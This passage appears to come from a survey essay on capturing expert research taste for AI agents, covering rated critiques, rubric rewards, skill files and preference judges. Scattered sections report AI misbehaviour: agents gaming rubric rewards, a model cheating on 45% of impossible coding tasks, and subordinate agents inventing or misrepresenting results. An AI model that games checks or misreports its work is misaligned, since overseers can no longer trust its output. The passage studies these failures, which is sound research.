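A critique covers only one result. In the next team's data, the deceptive answers might be longer than the honest ones, and an agent that has learned to look for instructions would miss this. A researcher who has written several critiques could draw a better rule from them, such as "list every way in which your deceptive and honest cases differ apart from deception, and find cases without each difference." An agent that follows this rule still has to think of the differences, and the critiques show which ones experienced reviewers have noticed, so a laboratory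 would do well to record both the rule and the critiques.

### Rating arguments

Some critiques are wrong, so a collection of them is more useful if somebody has judged their quality. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) did this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* for what they call conceptual questions, which have no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for settling them, but on which people can still make progress by argument. Most philosophical questions are of this kind, and so are some alignment questions, such as what should count as deception. Cooper and colleagues think people can judge an argument more reliably than a conclusion. For example, two people who disagree about utilitarianism may well agree on which objections to it are serious.

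The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, and five other people rated smaller shares. Rating a critique typically took 5 to 15 minutes, including reading the text. The raters gave scores from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality measures how much the text would suffer if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product measures how far the critique refutes the whole text. For example, a critique that refutes 80% of a claim on which half the text depends scores 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The other scales cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant content, whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and overall quality.

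Under the rubric, a critique that says only that a text fails to justify its claims should usually get a strength of zero. A critique that points to a particular unjustified claim usually scores little higher, unless the claim is obviously suspect. Giving reasons to think the claim is false scores much higher. An appeal to what most philosophers think gets no credit. By these rules, objecting to the deception test with "you have not tested out of distribution" would score poorly and the reviewer's critique would score well, although the dataset consists of arguments, not experimental results.

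One example shows how easily a bad critique can be mistaken for a good one. The text is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from two plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what she believes. Another critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. It scored between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9 and praised its precision.

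To measure agreement, four to six people independently rated 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of their differences, with the overall score counting for half. The raters' first scores were between 0.08 and 0.13 away from the group's final average, and their revised scores were about 0.06 to 0.07 away. GPT-5, the best model tested, was 0.17 away. This comparison favours the people because their own scores and discussion produced the final average. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's scores were 0.14 away from Cooper's first scores, and GPT-5's were 0.21 away.

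The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views on its conclusion, which supports the idea behind the dataset. Most of their large disagreements arose because they read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute something. Only three large disagreements remained after discussion.

This result is hard to compare with the near-chance agreement on research proposals in TASTE, though it looks much better. TASTE contained few bad proposals, whereas many of the critiques are plainly weak, especially the model-written ones. The critique raters also shared a detailed rubric and worked closely together. Their agreement shows that a small group can apply a written standard consistently to arguments, but another group might apply the same rubric differently.

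### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 the dataset, which had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, became the main part of a public measure of models' conceptual reasoning. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives it 60% of the weight. Another 20% comes from a consistency test, which checks, for example, that a model does not consider "A and B" more probable than A alone. The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about agents that face predictions or copies of themselves.

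Random guessing scores 0. Because the human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect an ideal judge to score about 85 on the critiques and close to 100 on the other two parts, so the ceiling is

$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling on the critiques in about a year.

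A high score on the index doesn't show that a model has good research judgment in general. Opus 5 predicted researchers' preferences in TASTE at close to chance, though it did somewhat better when it gave its own preferences. A model may be able to tell whether an objection succeeds but still be unable to predict which project experienced researchers would choose. A model can also do well on the consistency test while being wrong, as long as it is wrong in the same way every time.

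Cooper and colleagues found that a model could rate another model's new critique of a text fairly accurately when given the rubric and existing critiques of the same text with their human ratings. This is the most useful finding for anyone recording critiques, because a few rated critiques of one result might let a model judge further critiques of that result. Judging a result that nobody has yet criticised is much harder.

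### Agents that received criticism and did not use it

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could produce research that experts would accept. For each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions by human researchers, they gave the paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and rented processors for experiments. One of the original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference submission. These reviewers had spent months on the same question, so they could judge progress on it better than most referees.

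The agents did the engineering almost without help, running hundreds of experiments and dealing with repeated failures of rented machines. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

One question was whether researchers can control a model's personality by treating traits as directions in its weights. The agent chose five traits, including cheerfulness and caution, trained models on text typical of each one, and measured the result mainly by counting words typical of the trait. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute objected that this measure was potentially circular, because a model can learn cheerful vocabulary from cheerful text without becoming more cheerful in any other way. He also asked whether the results would hold for randomly sampled traits, or for traits chosen to make the method fail. His review is a worked critique because it gives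 a rival explanation and suggests experiments that bear on it.

The other agent had to design an alarm that sounds when changes in the data make a model that predicts from tables less accurate. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked better than existing methods, and concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "proof by example". A few failed signals cannot show that every signal would fail. He also listed in his review what would change his score, such as a clear account of how the paper's alarm differed from a published one.

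Both agents had already received much of this criticism in writing. Kirgis and colleagues gave each one access to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it pointed out that the traits were hand-picked and that a null result from six hand-designed statistics did not rule out an advantage. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

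A list of possible objections would therefore have added little. The agents lacked a sense of which objections were fatal, because the automated reviews presented the worst flaws alongside many minor ones. A written standard could have supplied this. For the second paper, the standard might have been that failed attempts cannot support a claim of impossibility, and that an agent whose main claim depends on them must drop the claim or find a general argument for it. For the first, it might have been that the agent must use a measure that shares no vocabulary with the training text before drawing any conclusion about control.

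Some failures happened despite written rules. Both papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues had set a minimum of 48 hours for exploration, unless another agent judged the exploration sufficient. The agent studying personality planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five hours. A program could enforce the page limit, and the minimum would have been stricter without the exception. A rule about when to start again is harder to enforce. The agents had the tools to restart with a clean record, and they had more than half of their model budget left, but neither abandoned its approach after the first day. A standard could require an agent to return to exploration if two reviews in a row raise the same fatal objection, and a separate program could check whether it did.

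Two papers are a small sample, and both reviewers knew that an agent had written the paper. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But a repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, and the reviewers' objections do not depend on who wrote the papers. Nobody has rerun the projects with the kind of written standard described here, so its effect is unknown.

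### From critiques to training rewards

An agent can read a critique, or a laboratory can use critiques to train it. The usual route is through a rubric. Someone turns each recurring objection into a criterion that a judge can mark as met or not met, such as "the test was tried on lies that no prompt requested", and gives it a weight. For each piece of work that the agent produces in training, a model checks the criteria and calculates a reward:

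$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the work meets criterion *j* and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to produce work with a high reward. This kind of training otherwise needs an automatic score, so using a rubric extends it to tasks that are hard to verify. The method became known as "rubrics as rewards", after the title of a 2025 paper.

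Adding up weighted criteria can misrepresent the expert's judgment. Suppose the reviewer of the deception test gives a weight of 5 to excluding the main rival explanation, 2 to testing on a new subject, 2 to stating the limitations and 1 to releasing the code. A paper that meets only the first criterion scores 0.5, and so does a paper that meets only the other three. The reviewer would take the first paper seriously and reject the second, but training on this score would reward both equally.

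A laboratory can avoid this by setting the reward to zero whenever a fatal flaw remains. The geometric mean in the August study had a similar effect, and the product of strength and centrality is also zero if either is zero. But an agent then learns nothing from partial progress while the flaw remains, and it has much more to gain by fooling the judge about that one criterion.

A model can also meet a criterion without serving its purpose. For example, Nguyen praised the agent's paper for documenting its limitations extremely well and still gave it the lowest possible score. Referees value statements of limitations because an author who writes them has usually thought about what the evidence supports. If a rubric rewards these statements directly, a model can learn to add caveats to a weak experiment instead of improving it. An agent could also meet the criterion about unrequested lies by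 training a model to lie whenever a certain word appears, which replaces one giveaway with another.

Under the rubric for rating critiques, adding a failed objection to a good critique should not normally lower the product of its strength and centrality scores. This is reasonable for measuring how much damage a critique does, but a model rewarded on the product alone would learn to list every objection it could produce. The separate scores for correctness and irrelevant content discourage this. The overall score does too, since a confused, error-filled critique that contains a perfect refutation might earn only half marks.

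The judge can introduce further errors. In the dataset, the long critiques that the research team wrote are almost always strong, and those that models wrote are disproportionately weak. Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could therefore do well by recognising differences between the two groups without understanding the arguments. Used as a judge, such a model would reward agents for imitating the team's style.

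A rubric can still be useful, as the improvement from scoring instructions in TASTE suggests. But its wording matters more when it is used to reward an agent, because training reinforces whatever scores well, even if the research is poor. A laboratory could reduce this risk by keeping some critiques out of the rubric and having experts use them to check the agent's work. If rewards rise but the experts find no improvement, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the rubric rather than to do better research.

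### Errors that pass review

Withheld critiques are useful only if experts can recognise good work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), argues that experts cannot do this on some of the most important tasks, even assuming the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an honesty test implies about a future model's behaviour.

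Agents trained on people's approval learn to produce work that people approve, which can include flawed work of this kind. Suppose a batch of papers contains 60 errors that reviewers always catch and 10 that they never catch. If training removes only the 60, reviewers will see no errors in the work, and further training on their approval cannot improve it.

Agents may also make mistakes that human researchers rarely make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under evaluation that it is being tested. Critiques of human papers probably wouldn't mention this mistake, so the collection also needs critiques of agents' work, such as the reviews by Africa and Nguyen. Experts have to keep adding critiques as agents change.

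A further problem arises when somebody combines many results into a judgment that a model is safe. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance that its next model is secretly pursuing other aims at 20%, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose that all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, that there is still a 10% chance that the theory is false, and that if it is false the papers show nothing. The chance is then

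$$0.9 \times 0.0002 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \approx 0.02$$

or about 2%, more than 80 times as high. Every paper could pass a careful review, because the mistake lies in treating the papers as independent. Worked critiques of single results would not reveal it. A laboratory also needs critiques of whole bodies of evidence, in which an expert points out what the results have in common and which experiment would still be informative if the shared assumption failed. Using one written standard for every paper adds another shared assumption.

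Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples rather than an experiment. They report, for instance, that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but people detected that cheating, and undetected errors are hard to count. Other sciences have made progress despite poor individual judgment because later experiments exposed the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues answer that alignment may not get this chance, since a laboratory could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

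Their proposals for further research include a way to test a written standard, using a subject in which tasks are easy for an expert to judge and hard for anyone else. Researchers could hide errors in papers on that subject, give non-experts or agents the expert's written standard, and count how many errors they find with and without it. Because the expert knows the right answers, the trial would measure whether the standard transfers the expert's judgment, but not how it performs on questions the expert can't answer either.

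### Empirical and conceptual work

How much of alignment research is exposed to this problem depends on how people evaluate it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, people mainly ask whether some measure improved. In normal science, they also ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the rest of the data. These questions are less precise, but scientists have a good record of answering them because they can keep testing their ideas against new data and can check mathematics. In conceptual research, people have to rely mostly on thinking about the question, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

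All three occur in the deception test. Raising its score from 95 to 97 is number-go-up. Finding out whether it detects the instruction to lie is normal science. Worked critiques are most valuable for normal science because an agent can run the experiment the reviewer describes and find out if the reviewer's suspicion is wrong. Whether the laboratory's definition of deception is right for a release decision is a conceptual question. A reviewer can record an argument about it and others can rate the argument, but no experiment will reveal a mistake they all share.

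Carlsmith considers much alignment research normal science, so he is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful because even an ordinary experiment contributes to safety only through a judgment about what it implies for a more capable model. The two positions are partly compatible, since a recorded standard can be quite reliable for judging whether an experiment rules out a rival explanation but much less reliable for judging whether the laboratory should therefore trust the next model.

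Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. His example is a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. This is a good reason only if the suspect could not have invented such a story, and a superintelligent suspect could. Reviewers make similar assumptions about human authors. They take a long appendix of extra checks as a sign of care because the checks would take a person weeks, but an agent can produce the same appendix in an afternoon.

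Experts may leave such assumptions out of a written standard. If a reviewer normally accepts a colleague's word that she read 50 transcripts, the version for agents should require the transcripts and her notes on each one. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases where a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent, which had explicit instructions to check, caught all five.

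## Annotated examples and expert skill files

Researchers can record their judgment by commenting on cases they have already decided, without stating a general rule. These annotated examples can preserve distinctions that a rule would omit, because the expert doesn't need to know beforehand which features of a case matter. But an agent that sees only the case and the verdict has to infer the reasons for the verdict, and several explanations will usually fit.

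### Two similar proposals

Suppose a research lead receives these two proposals for detecting sycophancy. Both involve training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input.

> Proposal A: We will train a probe to detect when a model agrees with a user who is wrong. We will use 500 conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model and compare the probe with a second model that reads the conversations. The project will take two weeks.
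>
> Proposal B: We will train a probe to detect when a model agrees with a user who is wrong. We will use 5,000 conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model and compare probes on every layer. The project will take six weeks.

She rejects B and accepts A, because A compares the probe with a method that uses fewer resources. Without that comparison, she could not judge whether the probe was worth using, even if its score were excellent. An agent that sees only her verdicts could conclude that she prefers short projects, small models or small datasets, and would then turn down ambitious work that she wanted.

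Proposal A has four features that B lacks: the comparison, the short schedule, the small model and the small dataset. If she accepts a proposal only when it has every feature on some list, any list drawn from these four would explain both verdicts. That makes $2^4 - 1 = 15$ possible lessons, and 14 of them are wrong. Her annotation on B could remove all 14:

> I reject this proposal because it doesn't test whether the probe works better than asking another model to read the conversation. I would accept it with the same model, dataset and schedule if it added that comparison.

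The near case in the last sentence has only one of the four features and gets the opposite verdict, so the other three cannot be requirements. An agent might still think that any cheap project is good enough, so the lead can add to her note on A that she would have rejected the project without the comparison, no matter how cheap the project was. A useful annotation therefore gives the verdict, the feature that decided it and a near case that would have received the opposite verdict.

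More examples are a poor substitute for these comments. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, treat a model that learns from examples as inferring which of several tasks produced them. In their account, each example multiplies the odds of the right task against a wrong one by a likelihood ratio like the one in the deception example. If every accepted proposal is short and includes the comparison, and every rejected one is long and lacks it, each ratio is 1 and fifty more pairs leave the odds unchanged. When the examples do separate the right task from every alternative, the error from choosing the wrong task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate that depends on the alternative hardest to distinguish from the right task.

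The same analysis suggests that annotators should use terms consistently. A user of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply", which a model could misread as "undo". If the same unfamiliar term appears throughout, the confusion it causes stays fixed while the evidence from the examples builds up, but the confusion can build up too if each example has its own unfamiliar wording. Although these results are about an idealised model, they are a reason for a team of annotators to agree on what they mean by a word like "toy" or "baseline".

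Researchers have studied ambiguous examples on much simpler tasks. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) uses reviews whose labels could be explained by several features, such as whether a review was positive and whether it came from a film site. The researchers also wrote explanations naming the deciding feature, for example that a review was shorter than 40 words. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) cites work in which explanations placed after the answers improved models' performance more than instructions did. It suggests that explanations may limit what a model infers from an ambiguous example.

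It also notes that models sometimes do well even when the answers in the examples are random, perhaps because they recognise a familiar task and fall back on their training. An agent grading proposals could likewise recognise the task and apply its own standard. Earlier work cited in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) suggests that models may also rely on cues such as formatting. Current models are much stronger, but many models in TASTE still searched the annotated examples for a researcher's habits. None of these studies tested near cases on research proposals.

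### Recording how sure the expert was

An annotation should also record how certain the expert was. *Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converted laboratory notebooks into skill files, which are packages of instructions and reference material that an agent loads when a task requires them. Each instruction had a link to the original note and a label marking it as a fact, a judgment or a suggestion. A fact could justify a strong action such as cutting data, a judgment called for caution and further review, and a suggestion was only advice.

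The labels guard against two opposite errors. In "uncertainty laundering", a scientist writes that a reading may be unreliable and the agent discards the reading. In "directive loss", the scientist writes that part of a recording is invalid and the agent keeps that part, treating a firm instruction as one more opinion. In a small test on three real laboratory sessions, only the labelled files, out of seven set-ups, avoided both errors. The label "fact" means only that the author expressed no doubt, and the researchers do not claim to recover expertise that the scientist never wrote down.

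Alignment researchers' comments mix facts, judgments and suggestions in the same way. If a reviewer writes "I doubt this dataset is any good", an agent should check the dataset before dropping every result that used it. The labels would also let a lab give less weight to opinions the expert held weakly. In TASTE, such opinions were a poor guide to what other researchers thought.

### How published work becomes a skill file

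Annotating examples takes up experts' time, whereas a program can compile what they have already published without involving them. Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, describes an open-source tool that starts from a person's name and works in eight stages:

1. It checks whether the name is ambiguous and settles which person to look for.
2. It searches for essays, talks, interviews, podcasts, frameworks, books, papers and letters, and by default keeps up to 25 sources.
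3. It saves text from each source, sometimes only an excerpt.
4. A language model extracts principles, frameworks, mental models, rules of thumb, quotations and practices that the expert opposes, and tags each item with its source.
5. It merges ideas that recur across sources and ranks them by how many sources support them.
6. It looks for each quotation in the saved text and drops those it cannot find.
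7. A model writes the skill file.
8. A model scores the draft against an editorial checklist and revises it, and the tool keeps the version with the highest score.

A run takes about seven minutes and 38 calls to a language model. Across eight logged runs, the sixth stage, which checks quotations, removed 13.2% of them. When Kassis switched it off for three experts, two of the 36 quotations in the finished files were invented and attributed to living people. With the check on, none of the 34 quotations were invented, though the tool credited one real quotation to the wrong source.

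The result reads like a list of maxims. The file on Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, includes the principle "Keep the AI on a Leash" and explains that people should verify AI work in small chunks. An agent cannot tell from this how small the chunks should be or when Karpathy would make an exception. Such details would appear in past cases with the expert's verdict, but the fourth stage has no category for these. Ranking by number of sources also favours what an expert repeats in every talk over a difficult decision explained once.

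### Sounding like an expert and deciding like one

A skill file might help an agent know what an expert has said, sound like the expert, or make the decisions the expert would make. Kassis tested each of these with files on four well-known AI researchers: Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean.

An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked under four conditions: no file, a one-line persona telling it to approach tasks as the expert would, a longer profile that a Gemini model had written from memory, and the MIMEO file. The profile and the MIMEO file were similar in length and format. Models from different developers graded the answers.

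| Test | No file | One-line persona | Profile from memory | MIMEO file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure statements recalled, out of 20 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| Wrong positions attributed to the expert, out of 20 | 0 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 0 |
| Expert identified from short answers (chance is 25%) | – | 67–83% | 71–96% | 63–92% |
| Planted problems found in engineering tasks | 97% | 96% | 97% | 96% |

Ranges cover the four graders, and the other figures come from the main grader. The perfect score for recall means little, because Kassis took the questions from the material used to build the files. A keyword search of the same sources answered 15 to 17 of the 20 questions, and the sample is too small to show whether compiling a file in advance works better than searching when a question comes up.

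The clearest benefit of using real sources was that the agent did not invent opinions for the expert. When asked what Kaiming He considers the most important discovery of deep learning, both personas without sources answered residual connections, but his recorded answer is that deep representations transfer to new tasks. With no file, the agent tended to say it didn't know.

On short open questions, all three personas made the agent sound recognisably like the expert, and the one-line version was nearly as easy to identify as the others. When Kassis added several pages of task material to the same questions, identification fell by about 20 points. On the engineering tasks, judges could barely identify the expert from MIMEO answers. Two of the four judges thought answers written without sources sounded more like the expert, perhaps because these matched the judges' own stereotypes, and the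 other two had no clear preference.

The tests were too easy to show whether the agent decided like the expert. In one task, the agent had to find six weaknesses in the evidence for a new training method, such as comparing a carefully tuned method with an untuned one. Across tasks of this kind, it found nearly all the weaknesses without a skill file. Kassis also wrote 16 scenarios based on principles from the experts' work. In one, the agent had to choose whether to keep tuning a failing 100-layer network or restructure it. The agent made at least 15 of the 16 expected choices in every condition, because the model already treated these principles as ordinary good practice.

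A harder test would use decisions where the expert disagrees with the model's usual answer, as Kassis proposes. A laboratory would most want the expert's judgment in these cases. The agent would also have to open the file. In a small trial that left this choice to the agent, it opened a file in 5 of 16 runs and never opened the one on Sutton.

Kassis says that MIMEO compiles a public record and does not claim to capture tacit knowledge. A later system might add interviews about particular cases or months of shadowing an expert at work, and compare its choices with the expert's on new cases. The experts in MIMEO's public gallery did not approve their files and cannot correct or remove them, which Kassis calls an unresolved defect. Without the expert's review, a file can also be inaccurate, because it can preserve a view the expert has since abandoned or turn a qualified remark into a rule.

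### Two scholars rebuilt from their publications

Deng and Liu extracted something closer to judgment from the writings of two scholars of cultural heritage, about 1,742 pages by one and 35 works by the other. They looked for eight kinds of feature, including how each scholar defines a subject before analysing it, what makes an argument weak or strong, and which apparently reasonable moves the scholar refuses to make. They kept a feature only if it appeared in at least two texts or three separate arguments.

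They then arranged the features into nine modules that guided GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, without retraining it. One module contained the scholar's standards for judging arguments, another contained the refusals, and a third described how the scholar's views had developed. The resulting bots reviewed a manuscript, commented on a doctoral proposal, wrote lectures and took part in panel debates.

One of the three academics who assessed the work gave one bot average marks of 4.6 out of 5 for peer review, 4.4 for supervision and 4.2 for lecturing. The main complaint about the lecturing was the lack of a question session. The assessors judged that the work merited a post of Senior Lecturer or above for both bots, and as high as Professor for one. Ten research students also gave average ratings of 6.4 to 6.8 out of 7, but they were personal acquaintances and said little about whether the bots matched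 the scholars.

Some of this quality may come from GPT-5.4 itself. Deng and Liu report that ordinary chatbots did not reach a passing standard on the same four kinds of task, but they give no scores and rely on their own judgment. The bots did reproduce more than their scholars' tone of voice, because they differed as the scholars do. One was stronger at enforcing the boundaries of concepts, and the other at turning ideas into research designs. The study measured the quality and character of the bots' reasoning, not whether they would make the same decisions as the scholars. A direct test would give a bot manuscripts that its scholar had already reviewed in confidence and compare its recommendations with the scholar's.

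Deng and Liu claim that publication already exposes much of a scholar's relational tacit knowledge. Scholars seldom state their thresholds and diagnostic habits as rules, because their colleagues share them, but readers can see them across a body of peer-reviewed writing. This is plausible for humanities scholars who write books alone, but less so for alignment researchers, whose papers often have many authors and usually leave out abandoned directions.

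Deng and Liu did not ask the scholars for consent, because they were testing whether anyone could extract the scholars' reasoning without it. They kept the scholars anonymous, did not release the skill files, and promised to destroy the files if the scholars asked. They argue that rules on consent and payment should be in place before such systems become common.

### Private records and corrections

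Private records may contain the missing decisions. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts a departing colleague's expertise from chats, emails, design documents, review comments and notes on past incidents. One file holds the colleague's practical knowledge, such as which security problems to check first in a code review, and another describes how the colleague communicates. An agent can load either file alone, so a laboratory could give an agent a researcher's standards without making it imitate the way the researcher communicates.

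Users can correct the files in ordinary language. If a user writes "he would not say that", the tool records the situation, the wrong response and the right one. This record lacks only the reason to be an annotated example. But the tool keeps such records only for corrections to the colleague's manner. A correction to the colleague's expert knowledge adds or replaces a section of the instructions, so the case that prompted it may be lost. The tool archives old versions, so users can undo a bad change. For research judgment, a laboratory should also keep the case, because a later correction may show that the new rule was too broad.

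Zhou and colleagues measured neither kind of resemblance. They describe the tool and how widely people share the files, but do not claim that a file reproduces a person or improves anyone's work. They warn that a correction can introduce the editor's bias. They also recommend that people explicitly agree to take part, and that the tool limit what it collects and how long it keeps it. In a laboratory, the records would include remarks by other people who had not agreed to take part.

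### What a file could take from one researcher's advice

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) collects the advice Ethan Perez gives to people he supervises outside Anthropic. Much of it would fit easily into a skill file. To get a model to do something, he tries the quickest method first. He starts by sending 10 to 100 messages in a chat window, then adds a few good examples to the prompt, then many. Next he generates several answers and picks the best, then trains the model on examples, and tries reinforcement learning last. He also gives numerical guidelines, such as keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours and testing on 300 to 1,000 examples.

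Some of these rules would mislead an agent if the file left out the reasons. The 16-hour limit lets a person run an experiment overnight, read the results in the morning and start the next one that evening. An agent doesn't sleep, so it should still aim for fast feedback but ignore the specific limit. Perez also considers it a very good sign when a supervisor can hardly keep up with the results, but an agent could produce that many on its first day, and the supervisor's attention would become the bottleneck. He advises against most reading of papers because a person learns more by running experiments for the same amount of time. Agents read much faster than people, and in the August study of alignment failures, agents did worse without a literature survey, though only in a single run.

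The weights that Perez puts on different skills carry a similar risk. He gives 70% to getting ideas to work quickly and 20% to driving a project's direction, with half of that 20% for choosing important directions. He explains that the weights depend on a person's role, and that he often sets the direction himself when his collaborators are new to research. He also limits the advice to highly experimental work and excludes interpretability. If a tool extracted the percentages without these qualifications, an agent that had to choose its own problems could wrongly conclude that direction matters little.

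Other judgments are missing from the advice. Perez leaves out how to choose a project, which he calls important but separate. He allows people to skip a step in his workflow if they have "a very strong reason", but doesn't list any. He recommends switching projects when returns diminish, but gives no cases of projects he dropped or kept. A skill file based on the tips could therefore make an agent work more as he recommends, but the agent would still have to guess which of two projects he would stop.

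Perez advises collaborators to build a mental model of what their mentor would say about a result or the next step, and to bring a ranked list of possible next steps to each weekly meeting, because people find it easier to rank a list than to come up with one. If a laboratory saved each list with the mentor's ranking and a sentence explaining it, these meetings would produce annotated examples of research decisions. The rankings alone would be preference data.

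## Preference data and trained judges

A mentor's ranking of five possible next steps contains ten pairwise comparisons. A laboratory that collects enough comparisons can build a judge, which is a formula or model that scores work no expert has looked at. Agents could consult the judge thousands of times a day.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to build a judge is to give every proposal a score, *U*, and assume that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one proposal to the other. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described this model in 1952:

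$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_A - U_B)}}$$

Two proposals with equal scores each win half the time. A program fits the model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose 12 researchers compare debate projects A and B, and nine prefer A. Another 12 compare B with C, and nine prefer B. Both results give odds of three to one, which correspond to a score difference of 1.1. A therefore scores 2.2 more than C, and the model predicts that 90% of researchers would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

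To score a new proposal, the judge has to calculate *U* from the text. It can use a weighted sum of features, like the equations Goldberg fitted to clinicians' ratings, or a language model trained to predict which of two proposals wins.

The judge's scores are only relative, since adding ten points to all of them changes no prediction. They can therefore show which of two hopeless projects is better, but not whether both should be rejected. To set a cutoff, a research lead could score a project she considers barely worth doing alongside the others and reject anything that scores lower.

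### What the choices leave out

In the earlier sycophancy example, the research lead accepted a short project that compared its probe with a cheaper method and rejected a long project without that comparison. Preference data would record only her choice. Suppose a judge gives a weight of $w_1$ to including the comparison and $w_2$ to being short. The two projects' scores then differ by $w_1 + w_2$, so any weights that add up to 2 explain her choice equally well. But those weights can favor different projects in a new pair where the long project includes the comparison and the short one does not.

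| Weight on the comparison | Weight on being short | Chance she picks the accepted project | Chance she picks the long project in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Only the first row matches her reason. One sentence from her would rule out the other two. Without it, someone has to suspect that the two features matter and then find pairs in which they don't occur together.

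Pooling several people's choices hides their disagreements too. If half of a group prefers simple first steps and the other half prefers ambitious projects, the judge gives both kinds the same score, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Averaging would hide the disagreement between the two researchers in TASTE about jailbreak proposals. A laboratory can avoid this by fitting a separate judge to each researcher, but then it has far less data for each judge.

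### Fifteen comparisons from each researcher

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to fit a judge to each researcher's preferences using very little data. Seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of proposals and said how confident they were in each choice. The team fitted each judge on 15 of that researcher's comparisons and tested it on the other 10. The proposals came from published papers, which a language model had rewritten to remove the results.

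OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first scored every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. (The last is about how well a proposal supports its claims to save computing resources.) These scores are the same for every researcher. A formula then combines them into a preference between proposals A and B:

$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\,[s_k(A) - s_k(B)] + \sum_r \alpha_r\,[a_r(A) - a_r(B)]$$

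Here $s_k$ is the score on criterion *k* and $w_k$ is its weight. The second sum contains conditional rules, where $a_r$ measures how far rule *r* applies to a proposal and $\alpha_r$ is the rule's weight. For example, a hypothetical researcher might value generality only in proposals that plan a proof, which a fixed weight could not express. The formula predicts A if *U* is positive and B if it is negative, and the Bradley–Terry curve turns *U* into a probability.

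Fifteen comparisons are too few to fit all this from scratch, so Fan and colleagues started every researcher from a shared population formula. They trained the shared parts with a procedure they call Privileged Hindsight Distillation, which leaves the models' parameters fixed. A student model gets only the proposal and earlier literature, while a teacher model also gets information on how the research turned out, including its results and later citations. When the student misjudges a case, the teacher diagnoses the error and proposes a change to the scoring instructions, the rules or a store of notes. A separate check rejects any change that reveals an outcome, and the system keeps the rest only if they improve performance on other examples.

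In one case, the student kept giving top novelty scores to new arrangements of known methods. The revised instructions reserve a 3 for something like a new primitive or formal object. On one test proposal, they corrected the novelty score and reduced the average error across the six criteria from 0.67 to 0.50 points, but they also made a correct generality score wrong. Over the whole test set, the average error fell from 0.216 to 0.183.

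The word "population" is a little misleading here, because language models, not a group of researchers, labeled the pairs for the shared formula. Each label was the majority verdict of three models that had seen how the research turned out and how people received it. The reference scores for the six criteria also came from a model.

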